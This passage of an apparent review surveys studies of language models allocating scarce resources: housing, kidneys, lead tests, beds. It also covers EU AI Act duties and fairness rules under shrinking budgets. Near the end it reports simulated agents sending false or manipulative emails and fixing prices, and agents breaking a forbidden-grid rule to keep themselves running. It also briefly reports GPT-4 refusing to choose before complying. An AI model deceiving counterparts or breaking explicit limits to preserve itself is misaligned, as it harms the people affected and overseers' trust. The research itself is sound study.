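| Llama, one run with the other | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek, one run with the other | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Llama with the VI-SPDAT score | −0.18, −0.19 | −0.07, −0.20 | −0.15, −0.16 |
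| DeepSeek with the VI-SPDAT score | 0.12, 0.07 | 0.22, 0.17 | 0.06, 0.04 |

A household's rank depended heavily on the run. The factors behind the rankings also seemed to change between runs. Living in a car had a tiny effect on one of Llama's two rankings of families, but on the other it had the largest effect of any answer, in the opposite direction. Questions a household left unanswered were often among the strongest influences.

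On the same households, Llama 3 8B's agreement between runs rose from a ρ of 0.13–0.25 in 2025 to a τ of about 0.9 in 2026. The change of measure doesn't explain the rise, since τ is usually lower than ρ. The 2025 prompt asked only for a choice, while the 2026 prompt defined vulnerability and asked for a short justification. The researchers had also revised the later prompt repeatedly to make the answers more consistent, and they set the model to answer with little randomness. No experiment separates these changes, but the size of the rise suggests that reliability depends on the whole set-up, not just the model. An operator who rewords the prompt would need to test reliability again.

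The 2025 prompt also weakens the comparison with official vulnerability scores. Models had to choose which household to prioritise for transitional housing, a scarce and intensive form of help, and the prompt never mentioned vulnerability. A model that chose the household it expected to benefit most could disagree with a vulnerability score without making a mistake.

Pokharel and colleagues compared the rankings with caseworkers' decisions by calculating how often each ranking placed a random recipient of intensive housing help above a random non-recipient. Guessing would do this 50% of the time. For single adults, the figure was 69% for the VI-SPDAT, 62% for Llama and 51% to 52% for DeepSeek. For families and young people, every ranking fell between 51% and 57%, including the official ones. The VI-SPDAT had an advantage for single adults because caseworkers are supposed to take its score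 into account. What someone receives also depends on which places are free that week.

Official scores aren't a safe standard of correctness. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (Johnston, Koumoundouros et al., 2025) describes how Los Angeles used to queue people by VI-SPDAT score, although the tool's creators say they never designed it for matching people to housing. White clients tended to score higher than others. The city has since revised the questionnaire and now uses the score to decide who is eligible, not who comes first. The 13 local policymakers interviewed for the paper were open to an AI matching tool if it was carefully designed and people stayed involved in the decisions.

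A separate test in *Street-Level AI* shows that the choice of model can change which household is favoured. Eight models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose one household from each of ten pairs that 458 members of the public had judged in an earlier study. When Pokharel and colleagues showed them only a prediction of how likely each household was to become homeless again, seven models favoured the lower-risk household, while GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured the higher-risk one almost every time. Without a prediction, the models gave much the same answer whenever they saw the same pair, but their choices followed no clear principle across pairs. The public had shown a similar pattern. GPT-4 at first refused to choose, saying it wasn't qualified, but made choices after repeated prompting.

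### Which details decide who gets a kidney

Housing questionnaires contain dozens of answers, so it is hard to trace which ones affected a decision. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) used much simpler cases, in which two patients need the only available kidney and their descriptions differ in a few details. The paper compared answers from nine models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with people's answers from earlier studies.

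In the first set of 14 cases, patients differed in age, alcoholic drinks per day and number of dependents. Like most people, the models generally favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. But people favoured the patient with more dependents, while Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to favour the one with fewer.

The next experiment tested how the models weighed age, drinking and health against one another. Patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and were either otherwise healthy or in remission from skin cancer. That gives eight kinds of patient and 28 pairs. Dickerson and colleagues used pairwise ranking, ordering the eight by how often each was chosen.

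All the models agreed with people about the top two and bottom two patients. For the patients in the middle, people usually put age ahead of drinking, but sometimes passed over a young patient who drank heavily and had had cancer. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker. Under either rule, as under leximin, no amount of the second consideration can outweigh the first.

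In harder cases, the models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add and the hours the patient would work afterwards, and less to time spent waiting. For many models, having children could not make up for a record of serious crimes, though it could for people.

These priorities were not stable. In the main experiments, a model could see its earlier answers. When Dickerson and colleagues asked each question in a fresh conversation, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched from putting drinking habits ahead of age to putting age first. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro had no clear priority between the two. When a young heavy drinker was compared with an old light drinker in the same health, these two models picked whoever was labelled Patient A. A ranking system would normally ask the model about each pair separately, so the fresh-conversation results are more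 relevant. The system's operator should at least ask about each pair in both orders.

Answers varied far more between people than between repeated runs of the same model. Across the 14 cases, 17% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% for the models. A hospital that used a single model would therefore settle a contested question the same way for almost every patient. This has the merit of treating like cases alike, but it would consistently put the same kinds of patients at a disadvantage.

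### Lotteries and refusals to choose

A coin flip would give both patients a chance. When Dickerson and colleagues added that option, people chose it in nearly all the cases, but the models rarely did. Among the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, but still much less often than people did. Rewording the option, for example as "Both patients are too similar", made little difference for most models.

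Training helped only partly. The researchers fine-tuned four small models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people, then tested them on 10 further decisions from the same people. With no coin option, the best model, Qwen 3 14B, improved from 58% to 77% accuracy, about the same as a simple decision tree. The trained models also learned to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than three-quarters of the cases in which the person had flipped.

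Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, found almost the opposite. In their cases, two patients need a kidney and are alike except that Patient B used to smoke, drink heavily or take drugs, which can cause kidney failure. A doctor expects both to do equally well after a transplant. They tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, and compared them with people from an earlier study.

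| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the kidney to Patient A | 67.6% | 9.4% with reasoning, 24.7% without |
| Unfair to decide by Patient B's behaviour (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Patient B's own fault for missing out (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 2.9 |

The models chose to decide at random in 82.6% of their answers, compared with about 29% for people. The exceptions didn't answer like people either. Llama 4 Scout almost always chose Patient A, and GPT-5.4 mini gave the kidney to Patient B in about a fifth of its answers.

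In a companion experiment, Hosseini and colleagues found that models and people held patients like Patient B about equally responsible for their own behaviour, with average ratings of 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5. So the models didn't reach this result by excusing Patient B. People let responsibility affect who got the kidney, but the models mostly didn't. The researchers also examined the written reasoning of five models. In 97% of the answers that rated the patient highly responsible and still chose a lottery, the reasoning acknowledged the responsibility but set it aside in the name of fairness. This figure is rough because the researchers sorted the texts by keyword.

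Holding someone responsible for smoking is consistent with still giving them an equal chance of a kidney. Hosseini and colleagues describe the models as internally consistent and don't claim that the human answer is better. The practical risk is that when a model's output matches a doctor's view that a patient is to blame, the doctor may wrongly assume that it will also match their view of how blame should affect the patient's priority.

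The models were also much more sensitive than people to whether the patient could have known about the risk. When Patient B had no easy way to learn of it, the models' rating of Patient B's responsibility for the illness fell from 5.1 to 2.1 out of 7, and they chose Patient A 8% of the time instead of 24%. People's answers hardly changed between the two cases.

Hosseini and colleagues attribute the difference between their findings and those of *Who Gets the Kidney?* to the earlier study's patients, who differed in age, dependents and other details that could justify a choice. That can't be the whole explanation, because in three of the earlier study's 14 cases the patients differed only in how much they drank, and the models still usually picked the lighter drinker. A more likely reason is that the earlier prompts left open whether drinking would affect the transplant, whereas the later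 ones ruled it out. Most of the models in the later study were also newer.

The wording and the surrounding conversation had some effect on the lottery result. In a test of five models, the models chose "decide randomly" in 79% of answers and "flip a coin" in 74%, but "decline to choose" in only 59%. When all the models got the question without the earlier cases and questions, random choices fell from 83% to 64%. Most choices were still random, which is a problem for pairwise ranking because it needs a winner from each pair. The operator can remove the option of a tie, but then the model has to pick someone on grounds that it would otherwise have rejected. Allowing ties means the software has to settle the tied places, ideally with a real lottery that the people in the queue know about.

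### Lead tests for neighbourhoods

Models can also rank places. In *Can LLMs Help Allocate Public Health Resources?*, Afane, Wang and Chen (2025) asked models to distribute 1,000 blood tests for childhood lead poisoning among the neighbourhoods of each of three cities, Chicago, New York and Washington, D.C. The models searched the web for data themselves. The prompt told them to consider how many children were untested, how common lead poisoning had been, and how many residents had public health insurance.

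The researchers named the three highest-risk areas in each of three cities and counted how many of these nine areas a model also ranked in its top three for that city.

| Model and mode | Areas found, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5, Deep Research | 6 |
| ChatGPT 5, Agent Mode | 5 |
| Claude 4.5, Extended Thinking | 5 |
| Claude 4.5, Deep Research | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Deep Research | 2 |

The average was 0.46. No model put West Englewood in its top three for Chicago, although its rate of lead poisoning was among the city's highest. Two models left out the Washington postcode 20011, where the rate was nearly twice that of the next-highest area. Afane and colleagues blame these omissions on out-of-date figures and articles that described neighbourhoods as vulnerable without evidence. These are failures of research more than of allocation, and a health department could avoid many of them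 by supplying its own data.

The scoring has weaknesses too. The nine areas come partly from a priority score that the researchers designed, and the prompt didn't include its weights, so a model could have lost marks for weighting the evidence differently even if it read the evidence correctly. The weight for public insurance also differs between the researchers' description of the score and their printed algorithm.

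The count also leaves out how many tests each area received, which is the actual allocation. ChatGPT's Agent Mode gave its top three areas in New York a combined 110 of the 1,000 tests, while Gemini gave its top three in Washington 655. A more useful score would estimate how many children with lead poisoning each plan would find, since a testing programme is presumably meant to maximise that number.

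### What European law requires

Under the EU AI Act, a system that an agency uses to rank people for housing or emergency care would usually be high-risk. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to assess people's eligibility for essential public benefits and services, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. It also includes systems that triage emergency patients or set priorities for sending out ambulances, police or firefighters. A listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does only a narrow procedural task, but not if it profiles individuals. Ranking households by their questionnaire answers would probably count as profiling. Dividing lead tests among neighbourhoods may fall outside the list, because it doesn't assess anyone's eligibility.

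The company that provides a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, document how the system works, ensure that it keeps logs and design it so that people can oversee and override it. The system must also be appropriately accurate and perform consistently. ζ and τ could serve as evidence of consistency, but no score guarantees compliance because the Act gives no figure for accuracy or consistency. The agency that uses the system must assign competent people to oversee it and tell those affected that it is in use. Public bodies must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it.

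These obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments made in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on this list.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on such a system significantly affects them. The agency must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Hugo could therefore ask why Gail got the bed. If the answer is that the model's choices formed a loop and the software broke the loop alphabetically, he would have good reason to complain, though the Act wouldn't entitle him to the bed.

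## What changes as resources run short

An allocator's budget can change sharply from year to year. Aid from the main donor countries fell by 23.1% in real terms in 2025, and humanitarian aid by 35.8%, according to OECD figures cited in *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on software for deciding who gets aid first. After a cut of that size, the allocator's rule determines whether the loss is spread across all recipients or leaves some with nothing.

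### When a bigger budget leaves someone worse off

A rule is *resource monotonic* if nobody ends up worse off when the budget grows, which means nobody gains when it shrinks. The utilitarian rule can break this seemingly modest requirement.

Suppose two research groups share a computer. Ben's group runs many small jobs, so x hours are worth 4x to it. Ana's group trains one large model and values a long run far more than several short ones, so x hours are worth x² to it.

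| Hours available | Utilitarian hours (Ana, Ben) | Utilities | Maximin hours (Ana, Ben) | Utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0, 3 | 0, 12 | 2, 1 | 4, 4 |
| 5 | 5, 0 | 25, 0 | 2.90, 2.10 | 8.40, 8.40 |

Suppose Ben gets a benefit of 4 from each hour of computer time, and Ana's benefit is the square of her hours. With three hours available, the utilitarian rule gives them all to Ben, because 4 × 3 is more than 3². With five hours, it gives them all to Ana, because 5² is more than 4 × 5. Ben's benefit drops from 12 to 0 when the supply rises from three hours to five, so if he knew the rule, he would have a reason to oppose buying more computer time.

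Maximin can't make anyone worse off when the supply of a resource grows, if the resource is divisible and everyone always gains from more of it. Under these conditions, it keeps everyone at the same level of utility. A larger supply is enough to maintain the old level with some left over, so everyone's utility rises.

Under the utilitarian rule, too, no one gains from a shortage if everyone has diminishing returns. For Dina, Emil and Farah, the three physiotherapy patients, cutting the budget from 14 units to 7 halves every share, as it does under Nash welfare and the other alpha-fair rules. Under Hooker and Williams's rule, which gives priority to anyone within Δ of the worst-off, the same cut can increase a patient's share. With Δ set at 3, Farah's share rises from 2.94 units to 5.14. The smaller budget lowers the utilities the patients can reach while Δ stays the same, so the rule switches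 to maximin.

Maximin's guarantee that no one loses when resources grow doesn't hold when the goods are indivisible. Suppose Kay needs a shelter bed, and so do Leo and Mia, a couple who will come in only together. With one bed, Kay gets it. If the shelter adds a second, Kay loses her place, because both leximin and the utilitarian rule give the two beds to the couple to leave one person outside instead of two.

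### Strict and weighted priority

Public agencies often sort people into priority classes instead of maximising a welfare function. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, compare two ways of doing this. *Strict priority* serves the first class completely before the second gets anything, and shares whatever is left equally at random within the class where the budget runs out. *Weighted priority* gives every class a fixed fraction of the budget. A person in class i, which has nᵢ members and weight wᵢ, then has this chance of being served:

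strict: (B − number of people in higher classes) / nᵢ, but never below 0 or above 1

weighted: wᵢB / (nᵢ × sum of the weights), but never above 1

Suppose the three classes have 20, 30 and 50 people, and the weights are 5:3:2.

| Budget | Strict: chance in each class | First class's chance ÷ last's | Weighted: chance in each class | First class's chance ÷ last's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1, 1, 0.20 | 5 | 1, 0.60, 0.24 | 4.17 |
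| 51 | 1, 1, 0.02 | 50 | 1, 0.51, 0.20 | 4.90 |
| 35 | 1, 0.50, 0 | no limit | 0.88, 0.35, 0.14 | 6.25 |
| 10 | 0.50, 0, 0 | no limit | 0.25, 0.10, 0.04 | 6.25 |

Both rules are resource monotonic, since no one's chance falls as the budget grows. But under strict priority, the ratio of the first class's chance to the last's grows without limit as the budget falls towards 50. Under weighted priority, the ratio rises to 6.25 as the budget falls to 40, because every member of the first class still gets a place while the other classes lose some of theirs. Below 40, a cut reduces every class's chance by the same proportion, so the ratio stays at 6.25.

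The limit can waste places even when the budget is fairly large. At a budget of 60, the weighted rule sets aside 30 places for a class of 20. In Moon and Guha's basic version, the ten spare places go unused, though a real agency would presumably reassign them.

Under strict priority, people in the lower classes also lose places when demand rises in the classes above them. With a budget of 60, ten more people in the first class would take all ten places that the last class had. Under the weighted rule, those ten people would affect only their own class.

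Ratios can make a small change look dramatic. When the budget falls from 60 to 51, only nine people lose their places, but the ratio between the first and last classes' chances rises tenfold. The difference between those chances rises much less, from 0.80 to 0.98. Moon and Guha suggest that an official will tend to look at the difference, while someone waiting for a place will notice how many times more likely other people are to get one.

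In shelter data from a large North American city, refugees are more likely than other people to be in families, which both rules favor over single adults. If the city could house only 5% of people, strict priority would house 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of everyone else, giving refugees a 26% better chance. With weights of 70:30, the advantage would be 13%. These gaps are modest because both groups include many families. The ratio between two groups becomes very large only when one of them has almost nobody above the cut-off.

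The case for strict priority is strongest when the first class can't wait. Suppose its 20 members will die without treatment, while the other 80 people can safely come back next month. With a budget of 10, strict priority saves 10 people. Weighted priority saves only five because it gives the other five places to people who could have waited, so five more people die under the more equal ratio. Moon and Guha accept that when some people's needs are acutely higher, an agency may find it ethically or politically impossible to use a lottery or serve people in order of arrival. But the case for strict priority assumes that the agency has sorted people correctly, and a language model whose rankings change between runs would move some people across the cut-off by accident.

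### Rules that change in a crisis

Hospitals normally treat the sickest patients first, but many plan to change this rule in an emergency. Under *crisis standards of care*, they favour the patients most likely to survive. Under New York's 2015 guidelines for an influenza pandemic, for example, ventilators go to the patients whose lives they are most likely to save.

Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, look for a welfare function that behaves this way. Simply switching from maximin to the utilitarian rule when welfare falls below a threshold can lead to a contradiction. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator, which multiplies a patient's chance of survival by 1.5, and two patients, a frail one with a 20% chance and a stronger one with a 60% chance. The utilitarian rule gives the ventilator to the stronger patient, for an average chance of 55%. Maximin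 gives it to the frail one, which raises the lowest chance to 30%. If a crisis means welfare below 40%, the utilitarian rule's 55% isn't a crisis, so the hospital should have used maximin, but maximin's 30% is a crisis, so it should have used the utilitarian rule.

Their solution is to blend the two rules and let the welfare score, v, set the blend. In the simplest version:

v = (1 − v) × average chance + v × lowest chance

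which gives v = average / (1 + average − lowest). The better things are, the more the worst-off patient counts.

Now suppose there are 100 patients, 20 of them frail and 80 stronger, with the same chances as before.

| Ventilators | Who gets them first | Average chance | Lowest chance | Score, v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Frail patients | 0.540 | 0.30 | 0.435 |
| 20 | Stronger patients | 0.580 | 0.20 | 0.420 |
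| 19 | Frail patients | 0.539 | 0.20 | 0.403 |
| 19 | Stronger patients | 0.577 | 0.20 | 0.419 |

With 20 ventilators, all the frail patients get one, but with 19, none of them do. Once one frail patient has to go without, treating the other 19 no longer raises the lowest chance, so the rule gives all the remaining ventilators to stronger patients. Nineteen stronger patients therefore gain from the loss of a ventilator, which means the rule isn't resource monotonic. Echenique and colleagues prove that the model always has some tipping point, and that a hospital reaches it sooner when more of its patients are frail.

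The utilitarian rule and maximin conflict because a ventilator raises a stronger patient's chance of survival by 30 percentage points and a frail patient's by only 10. If frail patients gained more, both rules would put them first, however few ventilators there were.

Echenique and colleagues also describe welfare functions that do the reverse, giving the worst-off more weight as welfare falls. They cite governments that responded to crises by moving education money towards programmes for vulnerable students. Which shift is suitable may depend on the resource, since someone short of money may feel each further loss more keenly, while half a ventilator saves nobody. An operator who wants either shift should write it into the objective beforehand, because an allocator with a fixed rule, such as maximising the sum of users' welfare, won't change its priorities when supplies run out.

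### A triage decision split among agents

Shortages can also affect the agents that apply a rule. Arslan (2026), in *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias*, simulated a hospital after a disaster, where patients arrived over time and competed for beds. The hospital started with either five or eight beds, and occupied beds became free slowly. In one arrangement, a single call to GPT-4o-mini assessed a patient, decided on a bed and audited that decision. In the other, nine separate agents split these tasks, with four assessing patients, three allocating beds and two auditing the decisions.

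Patients came in pairs with the same medical details, differing only in one trait such as nationality, religion or body type. Arslan counted a pair as biased if the two patients got different outcomes. Of the 1,152 pairs tested in each setup, 6.9% were counted as biased with the single agent and 6.1% with the nine agents, a difference that chance could easily explain. Some of these cases may not be bias, since a language model can give different answers to identical questions. Testing identical pairs would show how often that happens, but Arslan doesn't report such a test.

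Splitting the work made bias easier to catch. The single agent flagged well under 1% of its own decisions, while the separate auditors flagged between 7% and 62%, depending on which of five policies they were checking.

How much they caught depended on their workload:

| Auditing of the nine-agent system | Biased pairs reviewed | Bias caught, if reviewed | Biased pairs never detected |
|---|---|---|---|
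| No limit on reviews | 100% | 81.6% | 18.4% |
| One review per time step | 65.6% | 85.7% | 43.8% |

The overloaded auditors judged cases about as well as before but didn't get to a third of them. In a follow-up, they reviewed decisions that denied a bed or mentioned a protected trait first. This raised the share reviewed from 65.6% to 91.7% with no extra capacity, and undetected bias fell from 43.8% to 20.8%. The fall in undetected bias could be due to chance (p = 0.092), because each group had only about 30 biased pairs, judging by the rates.

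Arslan varied the number of beds but pooled the results for five and eight beds, so the paper doesn't show whether a shortage of beds made decisions more biased. A shortage of reviews clearly did matter. An operator whose budget falls may be tempted to cut auditing first, and recorded complaints could then fall simply because nobody was checking.

### Agents whose own supplies are low

Other researchers have studied agents that need the scarce resource themselves. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,583 emails from 20 simulations in which language models ran competing vending-machine businesses for a year. The models had to buy stock, set prices and make a profit, and their instructions neither encouraged nor prohibited deception. A language-model judge classified 12.6% of the emails as misaligned. About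 two-thirds of these contained a false statement of fact, such as a claim to have made a payment that the simulator had no record of, and the rest involved manipulation, threats or price-fixing.

When an agent's stock was in the lowest quarter for its simulation, the odds that an email was misaligned were 1.58 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 2.29). That would raise a 12.6% rate to about 18.5%. But the finding is fragile because it depends on the judge. With two replacement judges from other companies, the odds ratios were 1.36 and 1.31, and neither was statistically significant. Counting only emails that all three judges flagged, the ratio was 1.10 (interval 0.71 to 1.70). A majority vote of the judges did give a significant result.

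Falling revenue had no detectable effect (ratio 0.85), but the interval was too wide to rule out a large effect in either direction. The strongest predictor was receiving a misaligned email from a competitor, after which an agent had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back.

Li and colleagues can't determine whether agents with little stock lied to get more or made careless mistakes. Carelessness is plausible, since among emails with at least one claim the agent could have checked with its tools, only 20.5% came straight after a relevant check. The data are also observational, so something else about the periods when stock ran low could explain the link between low stock and false claims.

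*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) presents a starker choice. Four copies of the same model each need one unit of power per turn to survive for 13 turns. They can draw on a shared battery, give power to one another, or tap a forbidden grid that supplies ten units at a time. The prompt warns that the grid powers hospitals and homes and that tapping it harms people. In the scarce version, all four can survive if each draws 2.5 units from the battery. In the other two versions, they start with enough power to survive without drawing any.

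Five of the 11 models changed their use of the grid by a statistically significant amount as power became scarcer. Qwen 2.5 72B used it an average of 19.7 times per run when power was plentiful and 31.3 times when it was scarce. A DeepSeek model's average rose from 18.0 to 21.0. Another of the five, Gemini Flash 1.5 8B, hardly ever used the grid in any version of the experiment, so its change was tiny. Almost no agents gave power to another agent, whichever model they ran on.

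The high number of violations when resources were plentiful matters more than the increases under scarcity. Qwen's agents broke the rule about 20 times per run even when they had no need to, so scarcity worsened an existing problem. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the game they played was openly artificial.

The agents in both simulations compete for resources rather than allocate them to others. An allocator has no stock of its own and doesn't bargain with its recipients. It could still behave badly under scarcity, for example by reporting a better total than it achieved, but neither simulation tests this. The simulations are therefore only weak evidence about how an allocator would treat recipients when its budget falls.

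### Tests that vary an allocator's budget

No published study appears to have tested scarcity directly by asking a language model to divide a resource among the same people several times, with a different budget each time. Shi and colleagues varied how much the mayor of their simulated town could write, but that limits the mayor's reasoning, not the resources available to distribute. Afane and colleagues gave the models the same budget of 1,000 lead tests for every city.

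Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, had two language models negotiate over hospital supplies for eight patients. In the example they print, there are three intensive care beds for the five patients who need them, but enough ventilators for the two patients who need those. They don't compare the same patients under larger and smaller stocks.

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) comes closer to testing scarcity, though it wasn't designed to. Fourteen models divided $10,000 among two, four or five people asking for help with rent, medical bills or education, so the average available per person ranged from $5,000 down to $2,000. However, the number of people seems to depend on which trait is being varied, so the effect of a smaller average share can't be separated from the effect of the trait. When the requests differed only in the claimants' names, the models overwhelmingly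 split the money equally. That is easy to do with $10,000, but with $500 an equal split might leave all five people short of their rent, and a model would have to choose between giving everyone too little to help and giving one person enough.

In *R³-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) varied the size of a budget shared among tasks rather than users. They gave each model six problems to solve under one budget of output tokens or computer actions, set at 20% or 80% of what the model normally used on such a set. The score was the number of correct answers, which is a utilitarian objective. They also ran each problem separately at several budget levels and used the results to calculate the best way to divide the shared budget.

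The division calculated from the separate runs beat the model's own in 71 of 72 comparisons across six leading models and tied in the other. No real allocator could match it, because it relied on hindsight. But an equal split, calculated from the same runs, also beat three or four of the six models (the paper gives both figures) at the larger budget when they worked without tools. At the smaller budget, an equal split would have given GPT-5.5 only 38 tokens for each mathematics problem, too few to solve almost any of them.

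The models' mistakes changed as the budget tightened. The table gives the most common reason that models with access to tools missed a problem the calculated division would have funded.

| Model | Main reason at 20% of normal use | Main reason at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Hy-3 | Spent the budget on other problems (95%) | Stopped after partial progress (38%) |
| GPT-5.5 | Spent the budget on other problems (66%) | Stopped after partial progress (55%) |
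| Claude Opus 4.8 | Spent the budget on other problems (59%) | Four reasons tied (25% each) |
| GLM-5.2 | Spent the budget on other problems (42%) | Stopped after partial progress (38%) |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Started too late (40%) | Started too late (43%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Failed to submit a complete answer (27%) | Stopped after partial progress (67%) |

Without tools, the models also favoured earlier problems. Although the order was random, every model was less accurate on the sixth problem than on the first at both budgets. The first problem took 17% to 24% of the output at the larger budget, fairly close to an equal sixth, but 21% to 53% at the smaller one. If language models treated people this way, those at the end of a list would lose most in a shortage, whatever their needs. Shuffling the list would spread the disadvantage among people but wouldn't remove it.

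Wang and colleagues also tried making three of the models take one step on every problem before continuing with any of them. This helped all three on programming, where running the code quickly shows whether an approach is working. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average rose from 2.60 correct answers to 4.10. The change made two of the three worse on mathematics, probably because a brief first look reveals little about which problems need more effort.

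In two other papers, models misjudged how much a task needed. In *ZEBRA* (2026), a model divided a budget among the stages of a job and left 30.2% of it unspent, because it gave some stages more than they could use and another too little. Two formulas left about 20% unspent. In *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.4 rarely paid for deep research on tasks that required it, even when the budget could cover it. On tasks that cheap evidence was enough to solve, all three models tested spent more as their budgets grew.

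Software can divide such budgets better than a model does, but it may do so by abandoning some tasks. CLEAR, the method in *The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (2026), estimates how much each query would gain from extra computation and gives none to queries whose expected gain is too small to justify it. Its advantage over an equal split is largest when the budget is smallest. No one loses out when the method skips a mathematics problem, but if each query came from a different user, it would leave some users without an answer so that others could have a better one.
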